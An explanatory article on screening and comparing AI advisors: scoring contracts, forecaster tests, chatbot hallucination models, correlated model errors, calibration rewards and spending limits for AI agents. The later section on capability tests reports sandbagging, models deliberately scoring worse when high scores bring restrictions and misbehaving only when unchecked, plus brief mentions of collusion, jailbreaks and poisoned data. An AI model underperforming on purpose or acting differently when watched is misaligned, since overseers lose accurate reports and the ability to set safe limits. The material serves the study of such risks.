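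The contract can also separate two advisors that both know something. Suppose one knows the probability to within 10 percentage points and the other to within 20. Against a perfectly informed rival, their worst expected losses on the comparison are $100 and $400. A bonus of $250 attracts the first and deters the second. Alcoa doesn't need to know which advisor is which, but it does need to set the bonus between the two losses.

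The contract's weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that two uninformed advisors that give the same forecast cancel each other out and both keep the bonus. Barreras and Riascos acknowledge this, and assume that each advisor is unsure what its rival knows and will say.

They also assume that guessers judge the contract by its worst case. Suppose instead that a guesser judges it by its average payoff, thinks 20 and 80 percent are equally likely, and expects any uninformed rival to say 50 percent as well. It will sign if it thinks the chance that its rival is informed is below 56 percent. Alcoa can reduce that threshold to about 6 percent by cutting the bonus to $50. Informed advisors would still accept, but two competing against each other would earn only $50 each, which may not cover the cost of becoming informed.

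### Comparing track records

With a long enough record, the principal can compare advisors without paying them by results. In the test Al-Najjar and Weinstein propose, the principal multiplies the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened and picks the forecaster with the higher product. If one forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain every day, the other gives 50 percent, and it rains on 70 days out of 100, the first forecaster's product is about 3,700 times the second's.

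They prove that such a test can identify the informed expert within a fixed number of periods, as reliably as the principal likes, even if she knows nothing about the process. As in the entrance test, if one forecaster reports the true probabilities, the other has at most a one in 20 chance of ever getting 20 to 1 ahead. A guesser can keep up only by forecasting close to the truth nearly all the time.

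This test always picks a winner, even if both forecasters are guessing. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a test that every forecaster can fail. It checks calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. For example, it groups together the months in which one forecaster gives unemployment a 40 percent chance of rising and the other gives it 30 percent. Unemployment can't rise in both 40 and 30 percent of those months, so if the two keep disagreeing this way, at least one will fail.

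An expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. An ignorant forecaster tested alongside such an expert fails under almost every process Nature might use. ("Almost every" has a technical meaning here, and doesn't imply that failure is likely in the ordinary sense.)

A stricter version of the test can fail a true expert. If no forecaster is informed, it fails all but one of them on almost every sequence of outcomes, and the remaining one can still pass if it knows how the others choose their forecasts. Some such weakness may be unavoidable. Barreras and Riascos cite a later proof by Olszewski and Sandroni that two ignorant experts can independently pass a comparative test, even with unlimited data.

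### An expert, a quack and a judge with a hunch

All these methods need an outcome to score, but someone comparing two chatbot answers often has only a rough idea of the right answer. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) ask how much a judge can achieve with only this rough idea.

Suppose a user asks two chatbots how much a company's sales changed last year, and any figure from −10 to +10 percent is equally likely. One chatbot, the expert, has read the accounts. The other, the quack, has no information about the sales figure. The user has a hunch that may be off by up to 5 points in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. She sees both answers and must choose one of the chatbots. Each chatbot's only objective is to be chosen, and both have been told which of them has read the accounts.

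This game has many equilibria, including one in which both chatbots give meaningless answers and the user picks at random. Hörner and Onuchic look for the one in which she is most likely to choose the expert. In it, the expert tells the truth and the quack draws a figure at random from the whole range, so over many questions its answers have the same distribution as the true ones. The user rejects any answer more than 5 points from her hunch. If she rejects neither, she favours the one further from zero.

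For example, if her hunch is +4, she finds anything from −1 to +9 plausible. If the expert says +7 and the quack says −3, she knows who has read the accounts and what the true figure is. If the quack says +2 instead, she can't tell. Both answers are plausible in about 42 percent of cases, and she picks the expert in half of those, so she picks the expert 79 percent of the time overall.

### Why she has to favour the surprising answer

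The table shows how the quack does with different answers when the expert is truthful.

| Quack's answer | Chance that it looks plausible | Chance of being chosen if she tosses a coin between plausible answers | How often she must choose it when it looks plausible | Chance of being chosen under her rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 25% | 42% | 20.8% |
| +5% or −5% | 44% | 22% | 48% | 20.8% |
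| +10% or −10% | 25% | 12.5% | 83% | 20.8% |

An answer of 0 is twice as likely to look plausible as an answer of +10, because her hunch is more often near the middle of the range. If she tossed a coin whenever both answers looked plausible, the quack would do best by always saying 0. She would then learn to distrust that answer, the quack would move to another one, and the equilibrium would collapse. To prevent this, she has to make up for the disadvantage of extreme answers by choosing them more often when they do look plausible. (Hörner and Onuchic call an answer extreme only if it is unlikely to look plausible in advance.)

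One rule that works sets the probability of choosing the more extreme answer based only on how far that answer is from zero. If it is close to zero, she chooses it about half the time. The probability rises to 63 percent for an answer of +5 or −5 and to 83 percent for +10 or −10. In the example with +7 and +2, she should pick +7 about 72 percent of the time. The quack then has the same chance of being chosen whatever it answers, so it is willing to spread its answers over the whole range.

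The quack also has to match the distribution of true answers exactly. If it gave +2 more often than +2 was the true answer, the user would have reason to distrust any advisor who gave +2. She can follow her rule only because two plausible answers are equally likely to be the expert's.

The expert doesn't gain by exaggerating, even though the user prefers extreme answers. If the true figure is +2, her hunch will be between −3 and +7, so an answer of +10 will look plausible to her only one time in five, whereas the truth always will. More generally, the quack can't gain by switching from one answer to another, and the expert would gain no more from the same switch because it would also be giving up an answer that is sure to look plausible. Hörner and Onuchic prove that the expert can't gain by lying even if the user always chooses the expert when neither answer looks plausible.

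### Why a binding promise adds nothing

Hörner and Onuchic prove that the user can't do better by announcing a rule in advance and sticking to it. Once the expert is truthful, the user is right exactly when she doesn't choose the quack, so she and the quack are playing a zero-sum game. By the minimax theorem, a player who can randomise gains nothing by committing first in such a game. The same theorem worked in the guesser's favour in the single-advisor results.

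She also isn't tempted to break her rule, since following it never means choosing an answer she finds less credible. A longer debate wouldn't help her. If her hunch is accurate to within less than 2.5 points (a quarter of the distance from the middle of the range to its end), she does worse when the chatbots speak in turn and the second hears the first before it answers.

The result requires that she choose one of the two chatbots and that there be no payments. If she could commit to a rule and refuse both, she could always find out which was the expert, because both chatbots know which one it is. But two AI systems from different providers will often not know what each other has read.

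### What the model predicts about chatbots

In one common form of training, people compare two answers to the same question, and the developer rewards the model for answers like the preferred ones. Hörner and Onuchic treat the expert as a system with access to the right document or database and the quack as one without it. Their model implies that such comparisons can keep the informed system honest, and that hallucinations come from uninformed systems trying to win the comparison.

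It also predicts that, in the basic case, the hallucinations have the same distribution as true answers, so on average they don't lean towards what the user already believes. They become more sycophantic when true answers cluster tightly in the middle, because the quack may then avoid the extremes altogether.

A good reputation has a similar effect. Suppose the user thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the first chatbot has read the accounts. If it hasn't, it will stick to figures between −6.7 and +6.7, while the second chatbot will still use the whole range when it guesses. Researchers could test this by telling users which system wrote each answer and checking whether the favoured system's errors move towards what users expected.

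Users who already know more also learn more from the same two chatbots. A user whose initial guess is accurate to within 1 point chooses the expert 95 percent of the time and learns the exact figure for certain in 90 percent of cases, compared with 58 percent for a user whose guess is accurate to within 5 points.

### Whether raters behave as the theory requires

The theory requires people to favour the surprising answer when they can't decide, but raters seem to do the opposite. Hörner and Onuchic cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that raters in human preference data favour answers that match the user's beliefs. They also mention an experiment in which many people failed to pick out the expert when comparing expert and populist advice. Their theorem shows that an honest equilibrium exists, but it doesn't show that raters and models will reach it.

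A developer could let raters mark both answers as plausible and have software break the tie. The software would need rough estimates of how true answers are distributed and how accurate the raters' hunches are. It would also have to choose a single winner, because if the developer instead rewarded each answer according to how likely the rater thought it was to be the informed one, two plausible answers would get the same reward, and the incentive to give a safe answer would return.

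The model also assumes that exactly one system is informed. In ordinary preference training, both answers may come from the same AI system, so neither draws on information the other lacks. Hörner and Onuchic show that truth-telling still holds if both systems know something, provided the weaker one sees only a blurred version of what the stronger one sees. This could describe one system with the full documents and a rival with a poor summary of them. Their proof doesn't cover two systems that each have their own imperfect source, which is probably more common when the systems come from different providers.

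### Models that make the same mistakes

A rival can't expose a guesser's mistakes if it makes the same ones, and language models often do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced 33 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even across companies.

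Newer tests have found a similar overlap in models' errors when they give specialised advice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the models was right on 98.4 percent.

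Different AI models also tend to make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both correctly give an event a 70 percent chance will have the same error whether or not it happens. A high correlation can therefore result from knowledge the models share, as well as from gaps in it.

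Adding more advisors helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth only 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. By this formula, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth no more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. (The correct label was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable differences of opinion.)

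Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on the same 5.2 percent of the problems, while the correlations between pairs implied only about 2 percent. The estimate is rough because it comes from 17 problems.

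### Whether to pick a different advisor or a better one

Choosing advisors from different model families may not stop them from accepting the same false claims, even if it makes their errors less correlated. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this on 15 open-weight models by reading from their internal activations whether they treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one method of reading the activations, and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another.

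The reason is that shared errors depend on accuracy as well as correlation. If the two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both accept the same false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Suppose each of two models accepts 20 percent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8 percent. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it to 8.2 percent, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing each model's error rate to 15 percent lowers it to 6.8 percent. A principal choosing between a more accurate pair and a more varied one may therefore do better with the more accurate pair.

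Diversity still has some value when accuracy is equal. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for their diversity with other equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The reduction was 0.9 per 100 questions on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro and 4.3 on the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, where the diverse groups also left more questions unanswered.

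### Advisors that collude

Comparing advisors can fail without anyone intending it if the advisors make the same mistakes. If both of Alcoa's advisors run on the same model, they may give the same uninformed forecast and collect $500 each. In the likelihood test, identical forecasts leave neither advisor ahead. A user who gets the same invented sales figure from two chatbots will probably believe it, because two independent guesses would rarely match.

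Deliberate collusion has the same effect. Feinberg and Stewart assume that forecasters can't coordinate their random choices, since otherwise several ignorant ones "could act as one" and pass the test. Under Alcoa's contract, two guessers only have to agree on a number, and any number will do. Alcoa could refuse to pay the bonus when the forecasts match, but two informed advisors' forecasts would also match, because both would report the truth.

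It is safer to ask the advisors separately and find out whether they use the same underlying model. The principal can also include some questions whose answers she knows. For the others, Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." If both models accept both claims, she can tell that they share an error without knowing any arithmetic.

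The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the check caught between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It will catch fewer if developers train models to be consistent without making them more accurate.

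## Rewarding a model in training for admitting what it does not know

A developer does not need a rival advisor if it already knows the answers to some questions. It can ask a model these questions during training and choose how to reward each reply. Each question then works as a contract, which the model accepts by answering and declines by abstaining.

### The penalty for a wrong answer

The simplest way to grade a model is to give it 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with a chance *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so the model should guess however small *p* is. A model with no information about a stranger's birthday should still name a date, because it will be right about one time in 365 and a wrong answer scores the same as abstaining.

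Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *c* points. On average, answering earns

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

which is above zero only if *c* is less than *p*/(1 − *p*). To make answering pay only when the model's confidence is above a threshold *t*, the developer therefore sets the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). A model with a confidence of exactly *t* breaks even.

If the threshold is 75 percent, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At 80 percent confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model answers. At 70 percent, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model abstains. The table shows the average score for answering at other thresholds.

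| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The right confidence threshold for answering depends on what the answer is for. If a wrong answer harms the user three times as much as a right one helps her, she gains from an answer only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. If a wrong drug dose is 100 times as harmful as the right dose is helpful, the threshold should be about 99 percent.

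A threshold tests confidence, though, and a model can be confident without knowing anything that the user doesn't. In the earlier supplier contract example, an advisor that read nothing and always answered "no" was right 99.5 percent of the time. Only a penalty of more than 199 points would make that advisor abstain, and a model that had read the contract and was 99 percent sure would then abstain too. The remedy is again a set in which half the contracts contain the clause. With a penalty of 3, always answering "no" then loses an average of 1 point per question. Questions about birthdays don't need a balanced set because no single date is likely to be right.

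### How common tests may teach models to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) put much of the blame for made-up answers on right-or-wrong grading. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues start with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't memorised. They make this precise by comparing two tasks, producing valid statements and telling valid statements from errors. Any language model can be used for the second task by labelling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on the second task, provided that false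 statements greatly outnumber true ones and the model is well calibrated. For example, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, one should expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to abstain in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is difficult because developers want high scores on well-known tests, most of which give no credit for abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave none. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may score below a passable answer that contains made-up facts.

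Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. If each correct answer earns one point and nothing else counts, the second model scores 64 and the first scores 60. If each wrong answer also loses 3 points, the second scores 64 − 36 × 3 = −44, while the first still scores 60.

Kalai and colleagues want the well-known tests to adopt such penalties and to state the threshold in the instructions, as some school exams do. A model can then adjust to each test, whereas one that has to guess the threshold will be too bold for some tests and too cautious for others. (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 percent, but their own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

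*Innovation* (2026) objects that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines a fact as anything that the source documents might contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced a true statement that wasn't in Wikipedia. The objection applies less to the 2025 argument, because that argument works for any division of statements into valid ones and errors.

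Another difficulty is that some replies don't fit the categories of right, wrong and "I don't know". A biography with one wrong date is better than one with ten, and a model can also hedge or leave out a doubtful detail. Kalai and colleagues accept this and defend their three categories as a practical improvement on just right and wrong.

The leading models of 2025 largely ignored penalties that appeared only in the prompt, so the proposal probably also depends on developers training models to do well on the new scores. Giving models a search engine reduces hallucinations, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails.

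### How often leading models guess

The best recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from a firm that compares AI models. The test has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to Artificial Analysis, on subjects such as law, health, business and software. The firm calculates a "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

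The rate leaves out every question the model got right. A rate of 50 percent therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the remaining questions, and abstained or answered only in part on the other half. It doesn't mean that half the model's answers are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the rate was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50 percent for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google's models guessed much less, with rates of 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

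OpenAI's rates used to be far higher. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra on an older set of questions. Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that when it launched the test in November 2025, even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones.

A model with a high rate may still answer more questions correctly than its rivals. The next table converts the published percentages for three models into results per 100 questions and scores them with different penalties. The firm's net score uses a penalty of 1. The figures are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

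| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 65 | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 58 | 54 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 48 | 46 | 42 |

Claude Opus 5.5 comes first if wrong answers carry no penalty and a distant last if each one loses 3 points. It might abstain more often if Anthropic had trained it for the higher penalty. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses more than Argon, but it gets about ten more questions right for every two or three more it gets wrong, so the extra guessing raises its score at any threshold below about 80 percent.

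These figures also weaken the case against the well-known tests. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all compete on them, so how these tests are graded can't by itself explain why one model's rate is 4 percent and another's is 59, and developers evidently have a good deal of choice over their models' rates.

Some grading has also changed. The overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10 percent and avoiding hallucinations a weight of 5 percent. For a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results, one more wrong answer would lower the index about 1.4 times as much as one more right answer would raise it, so answering would raise its expected score only if it had more than about a 58 percent chance of being right. However, another 10 percent of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, an exam that gives credit only for right answers.

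### Training a model to state its confidence

Any single threshold will suit some users and not others. A developer can instead train the model to state its confidence in each answer and let users decide how much confidence they need. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this by subtracting a Brier penalty from the usual point for a right answer. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

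*y* − (*q* − *y*)²

At 90 percent confidence, a right answer gets a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one gets −0.81. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports confidence *q*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*p* − *q*)². The second term is the penalty for misstating confidence, so the model does best to report *q* = *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

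This reward is equivalent to offering the model the threshold contract at every threshold at once. Suppose the contract is scaled so that a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. If *t* is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the model accepts whenever its stated confidence *q* is above *t*, then its average payoff, doubled, is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, which matches the formula of Damani and colleagues.

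Not every proper scoring rule would work here. A model could cheat by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0 percent confidence, which incurs no penalty because the forecast is perfect. With the Brier penalty, this trick scores 0, which is never better than the *p*² expected from an honest answer. With a logarithmic penalty, the trick is better whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65 percent chance of being right. At 50 percent, for example, an honest answer has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19.

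Damani and colleagues tested their method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that is now old. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence.

They then compared stated confidence with the share of answers that were correct. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and took the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The last two columns of the table show averages over six other sets of questions, which the model had not trained on.

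| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. Right-or-wrong training made the model's calibration worse on other subjects. In a second experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems, the new reward reduced the calibration error on mathematics from 26 to 10 points.

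The HotpotQA result is less impressive when the goal is to tell which answers to trust. A model with 62 percent accuracy that assigned 62 percent confidence to every answer would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of about 0.24. The trained model scored 0.21, only slightly better. A randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if confidence were uninformative.

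Calibration remains difficult on unfamiliar subjects. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) includes a comparison model, based on a version of Qwen2.5-7B, whose reward came solely from the Brier score. After training on trivia, it had a calibration error of about 16 points on trivia and 33 on school mathematics. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the reward of Damani and colleagues but uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning as well as the figure it gives at the end.

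### How well models predict their own success

The hallucination rate counts wild guesses and sincere mistakes alike. A sincere mistake might be a false date that a model learned from its training text and gives with full confidence. A penalty for wrong answers would deter the guess but not this mistake, because it discourages only answers that the model has low confidence in. Every screening contract relies on the advisor knowing when it is likely to be wrong.

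Language models have some knowledge of their own abilities, but not enough. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, the source of the earlier experiment with paid programming tasks, found that most models, though overconfident, could predict better than chance which tasks they would succeed at. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models showed some improvement. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along.

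Practice and reasoning don't seem to help much either. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on models' self-knowledge, reports that models' predictions of their own success did not improve on familiar kinds of task. It also cites work by Hwang and colleagues in which better reasoning was not associated with better judgement of how complex a simple reading task was.

Small changes to a task can change a model's assessment of whether it can do the task. *Mirage of Mastery* (2025) gave models feasible tasks, altered the tasks slightly and asked again whether the models could do them. Every model changed its answer in more than 45 percent of cases, and the answers were most erratic in science and mathematics. The paper attributes this to models basing their confidence on having memorised a solution, which leads them to overestimate their ability to reason. The changed answers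 are clear evidence of inconsistency but weaker evidence of overconfidence, since a model that switches from "yes" to "no" on a task it can do is underestimating its ability.

*Metacognition in LLMs* describes more encouraging results. In some experiments, models could sometimes anticipate their own answers, and in others, both small and large models did better than chance at reporting their internal states. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's internal activations help predict whether its answer is right. A model may therefore contain better information about its reliability than it puts into words, and training could draw on that information.

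### When an uninformed model believes it is informed

Suppose a competent model is right 90 percent of the time but estimates its accuracy at 85 percent, while an uninformed model is right 50 percent of the time but estimates its accuracy at 95 percent. At a threshold of 75 percent, both answer. The uninformed model's estimate implies an average gain of 0.8 points per question, but it actually loses 1 point on average.

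Raising the penalty makes matters worse. At a threshold of 90 percent, the competent model abstains while the uninformed one keeps answering, and at 97 percent both abstain. No threshold makes only the competent model answer, because the uninformed model has a higher estimate of its own accuracy, and by that estimate answering always has a higher expected reward. A contract that pays or charges a provider for each answer has the same problem if the provider believes its model's inflated estimate.

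In training, a penalty for wrong answers can still help, because the developer applies it whether or not the model's replies took it into account. Suppose the model gives eight replies to the same question: six wrong answers, one lucky right answer and one abstention. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3, the average is about −2.1, so training strengthens both the abstention and the lucky answer. With right-or-wrong grading, the average is 0.125 and only the lucky answer scores above it. Over many such questions, the penalty should make the model answer less often where it tends to be wrong.

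This correction has two limits. A model that is certain of a false answer may not abstain in any of its eight replies, which leaves no abstention to reward, so the developer may first have to show it examples of abstaining. What the model learns may also not carry over to subjects missing from the training questions, as the calibration errors on other subjects suggest.

A principal who can't retrain the model can use past results to correct its confidence estimates. If answers with a stated confidence of 90 percent have been right 70 percent of the time, she can treat "90 percent" as 70 and require a higher stated confidence before relying on an answer. This works if the model is right more often when it states more confidence, and if the new questions resemble the old ones. If its answers are right equally often at 60 and at 95 percent, no adjustment to those figures will help her choose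 between the answers.

An entrance test is safer than a contract that relies on the advisor's decision to sign. In the 20-question test described earlier, a guesser gets 14 or more right only 5.8 percent of the time, whatever it believes about itself. But guessers that mistakenly believe they are competent will enter a test that other guessers would avoid, so a pass becomes weaker evidence of competence. If ten guessers enter for every advisor that is right 70 percent of the time, about half of those passing will be guessers. Requiring a second pass on fresh questions reduces that share to about 8 percent.

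## Limiting permissions and reliance when payment cannot do the work

An uninformed advisor that believes itself competent will accept the same contracts as a competent one, and it may pass a test by luck. The principal then needs protection that doesn't depend on the advisor declining a contract. She can limit what the advisor may do and how far its advice changes her decision.

Economists and philosophers have modeled such limits specifically for AI. Their models mostly cover AI systems with the wrong aims rather than ones that know nothing, so the results don't apply directly to uninformed advisors. But a limit that protects the principal from a hostile advisor usually protects her from an ignorant one too, although it is often stricter than she needs.

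### Why a passed test gives only a lower bound

In Bergemann and colleagues' model, an AI system can hide a capability but not fake one, so passing a test shows that it has at least the ability the test requires. A system that fails may lack the ability or may have failed on purpose (*sandbagging*).

Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which leading models scored worse after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. They add that a model can sandbag without understanding the situation. If developers retrain or withdraw the systems they catch misbehaving, the remaining systems will tend to be those that misbehave only when nobody is checking.

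*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which models were first scored normally on the exam benchmark MMLU and then instructed to aim for a particular accuracy. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also more prone to underperform. The experiment shows that models can lower their scores on request, but it doesn't show how often they would do so unprompted.

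A score below chance can reveal sandbagging. On 100 questions with two options each, random guessing gives 35 or fewer right answers less than 0.2 percent of the time, so a score that low suggests that the system could identify the right answers and avoided them. Psychologists use this method to detect patients who feign memory loss. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small language models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks the first option scores about 50 percent, the same as random guessing.

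### When permissions can rise with tested capability

Suppose a company lets an AI agent place orders. The right amount for an order is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100,000. The agent knows the right amount but always tries to spend $20,000 more. The company's loss is proportional to the square of the error. The company can't check each order, but it can set a spending limit.

The best limit is $80,000. A slight increase in the limit changes only the orders it was capping. This helps orders whose right amount is above the limit and hurts those whose right amount is below it. With a limit of *a* and overspending of *b*, the affected orders are those whose right amount is between *a* − *b* and $100,000. The gains and losses balance when *a* is in the middle of that range, so the best limit is $100,000 − *b*.

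Now suppose agents also differ in the largest order they can handle. The table shows the best limit for each agent if the company knew everything about it, first when more capable agents overspend less and then when they overspend more.

| Largest order the agent can handle | Overspending, if it falls with capability | Best limit | Overspending, if it rises with capability | Best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
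| $50,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| $75,000 | $20,000 | $75,000 | $20,000 | $75,000 |
| $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 |

If overspending falls with capability, the company can test the agents and apply the limits in the third column. The most capable agent would get a lower limit if it deliberately failed a test, and the others can't pass the tests that would raise theirs. The company tests only capability, but it does as well as it would if it could see each agent's capability and aims.

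If overspending rises with capability, the limits in the last column don't work, because the most capable agent can score as low as the middle one and get a limit of $75,000 instead of $70,000. To prevent this, the company must never let the limit fall as the score rises. The best it can do is give both agents the same limit. If they are equally common, that limit is $100,000 − √[(20,000² + 30,000²)/2], or about $74,500. The least capable agent can't spend that much, so the company might as well set one limit for everyone and skip the tests.

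Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of capabilities. If systems of middling capability have the worst aims, the best policy sets the same limit for all of them and a looser limit for systems that pass the hardest tests.

In their safety policies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise stricter safeguards for models that show dangerous capabilities. There are good reasons for this, but a capable model has an incentive to underperform if a lower score leads to more access.

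It isn't clear whether more capable models have better or worse aims. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites studies in which larger models were more sycophantic and more susceptible to poisoned training data, and one in which size was unrelated to resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) among models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) distinguishes consistent errors from random ones and reports that models' failures became more random the longer they reasoned and acted, while the effect of model size depended on the experiment. A company that doesn't know how capability affects its model's aims can still follow the rule that a lower score should never lead to a looser limit.

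The model assumes that every agent knows the right amount, so it has no charlatans. An uninformed agent would sometimes spend too much and sometimes too little, and a spending limit prevents only the overspending. The rule about scores also applies to competence if guessers rarely pass the test, which an entrance test with a stake is meant to ensure.

Two extensions change the advice on limits. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies a principal who has no idea which situations are likely, and finds that she can get a better guarantee by choosing the set of permitted actions at random than by fixing it in advance. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends the framework to many periods, where what the principal observes today can affect tomorrow's permissions. In one version, the agent's initial private information becomes less relevant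 over time, so the restrictions needed because of it shrink by a constant proportion each period. This supports expanding an agent's autonomy in stages. However, Tian also finds that permissions needn't rise steadily, because the principal may also have to restrict the agent to keep it from disobeying unobserved.

### Following advice only within a range

An advisor with no permissions can still do harm if the principal acts on what it says. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, ask how far she should follow an advisor that is honest with a known probability and otherwise reports whatever would hurt her most. They prove that her best policy is to use a *trust region*, taking advice inside it at face value and treating advice outside it as if it were at the boundary.

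In the earlier example of Alcoa's tax deduction, the company has to decide what share of the disputed tax to set aside. Its loss is the squared difference between that share and the outcome (1 if the authority disallows the deduction, 0 if it allows it). Without advice, the company puts the chance of disallowance at 50 percent. An AI advisor has better information, and its true estimate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. The advisor has a 90 percent chance of being honest.

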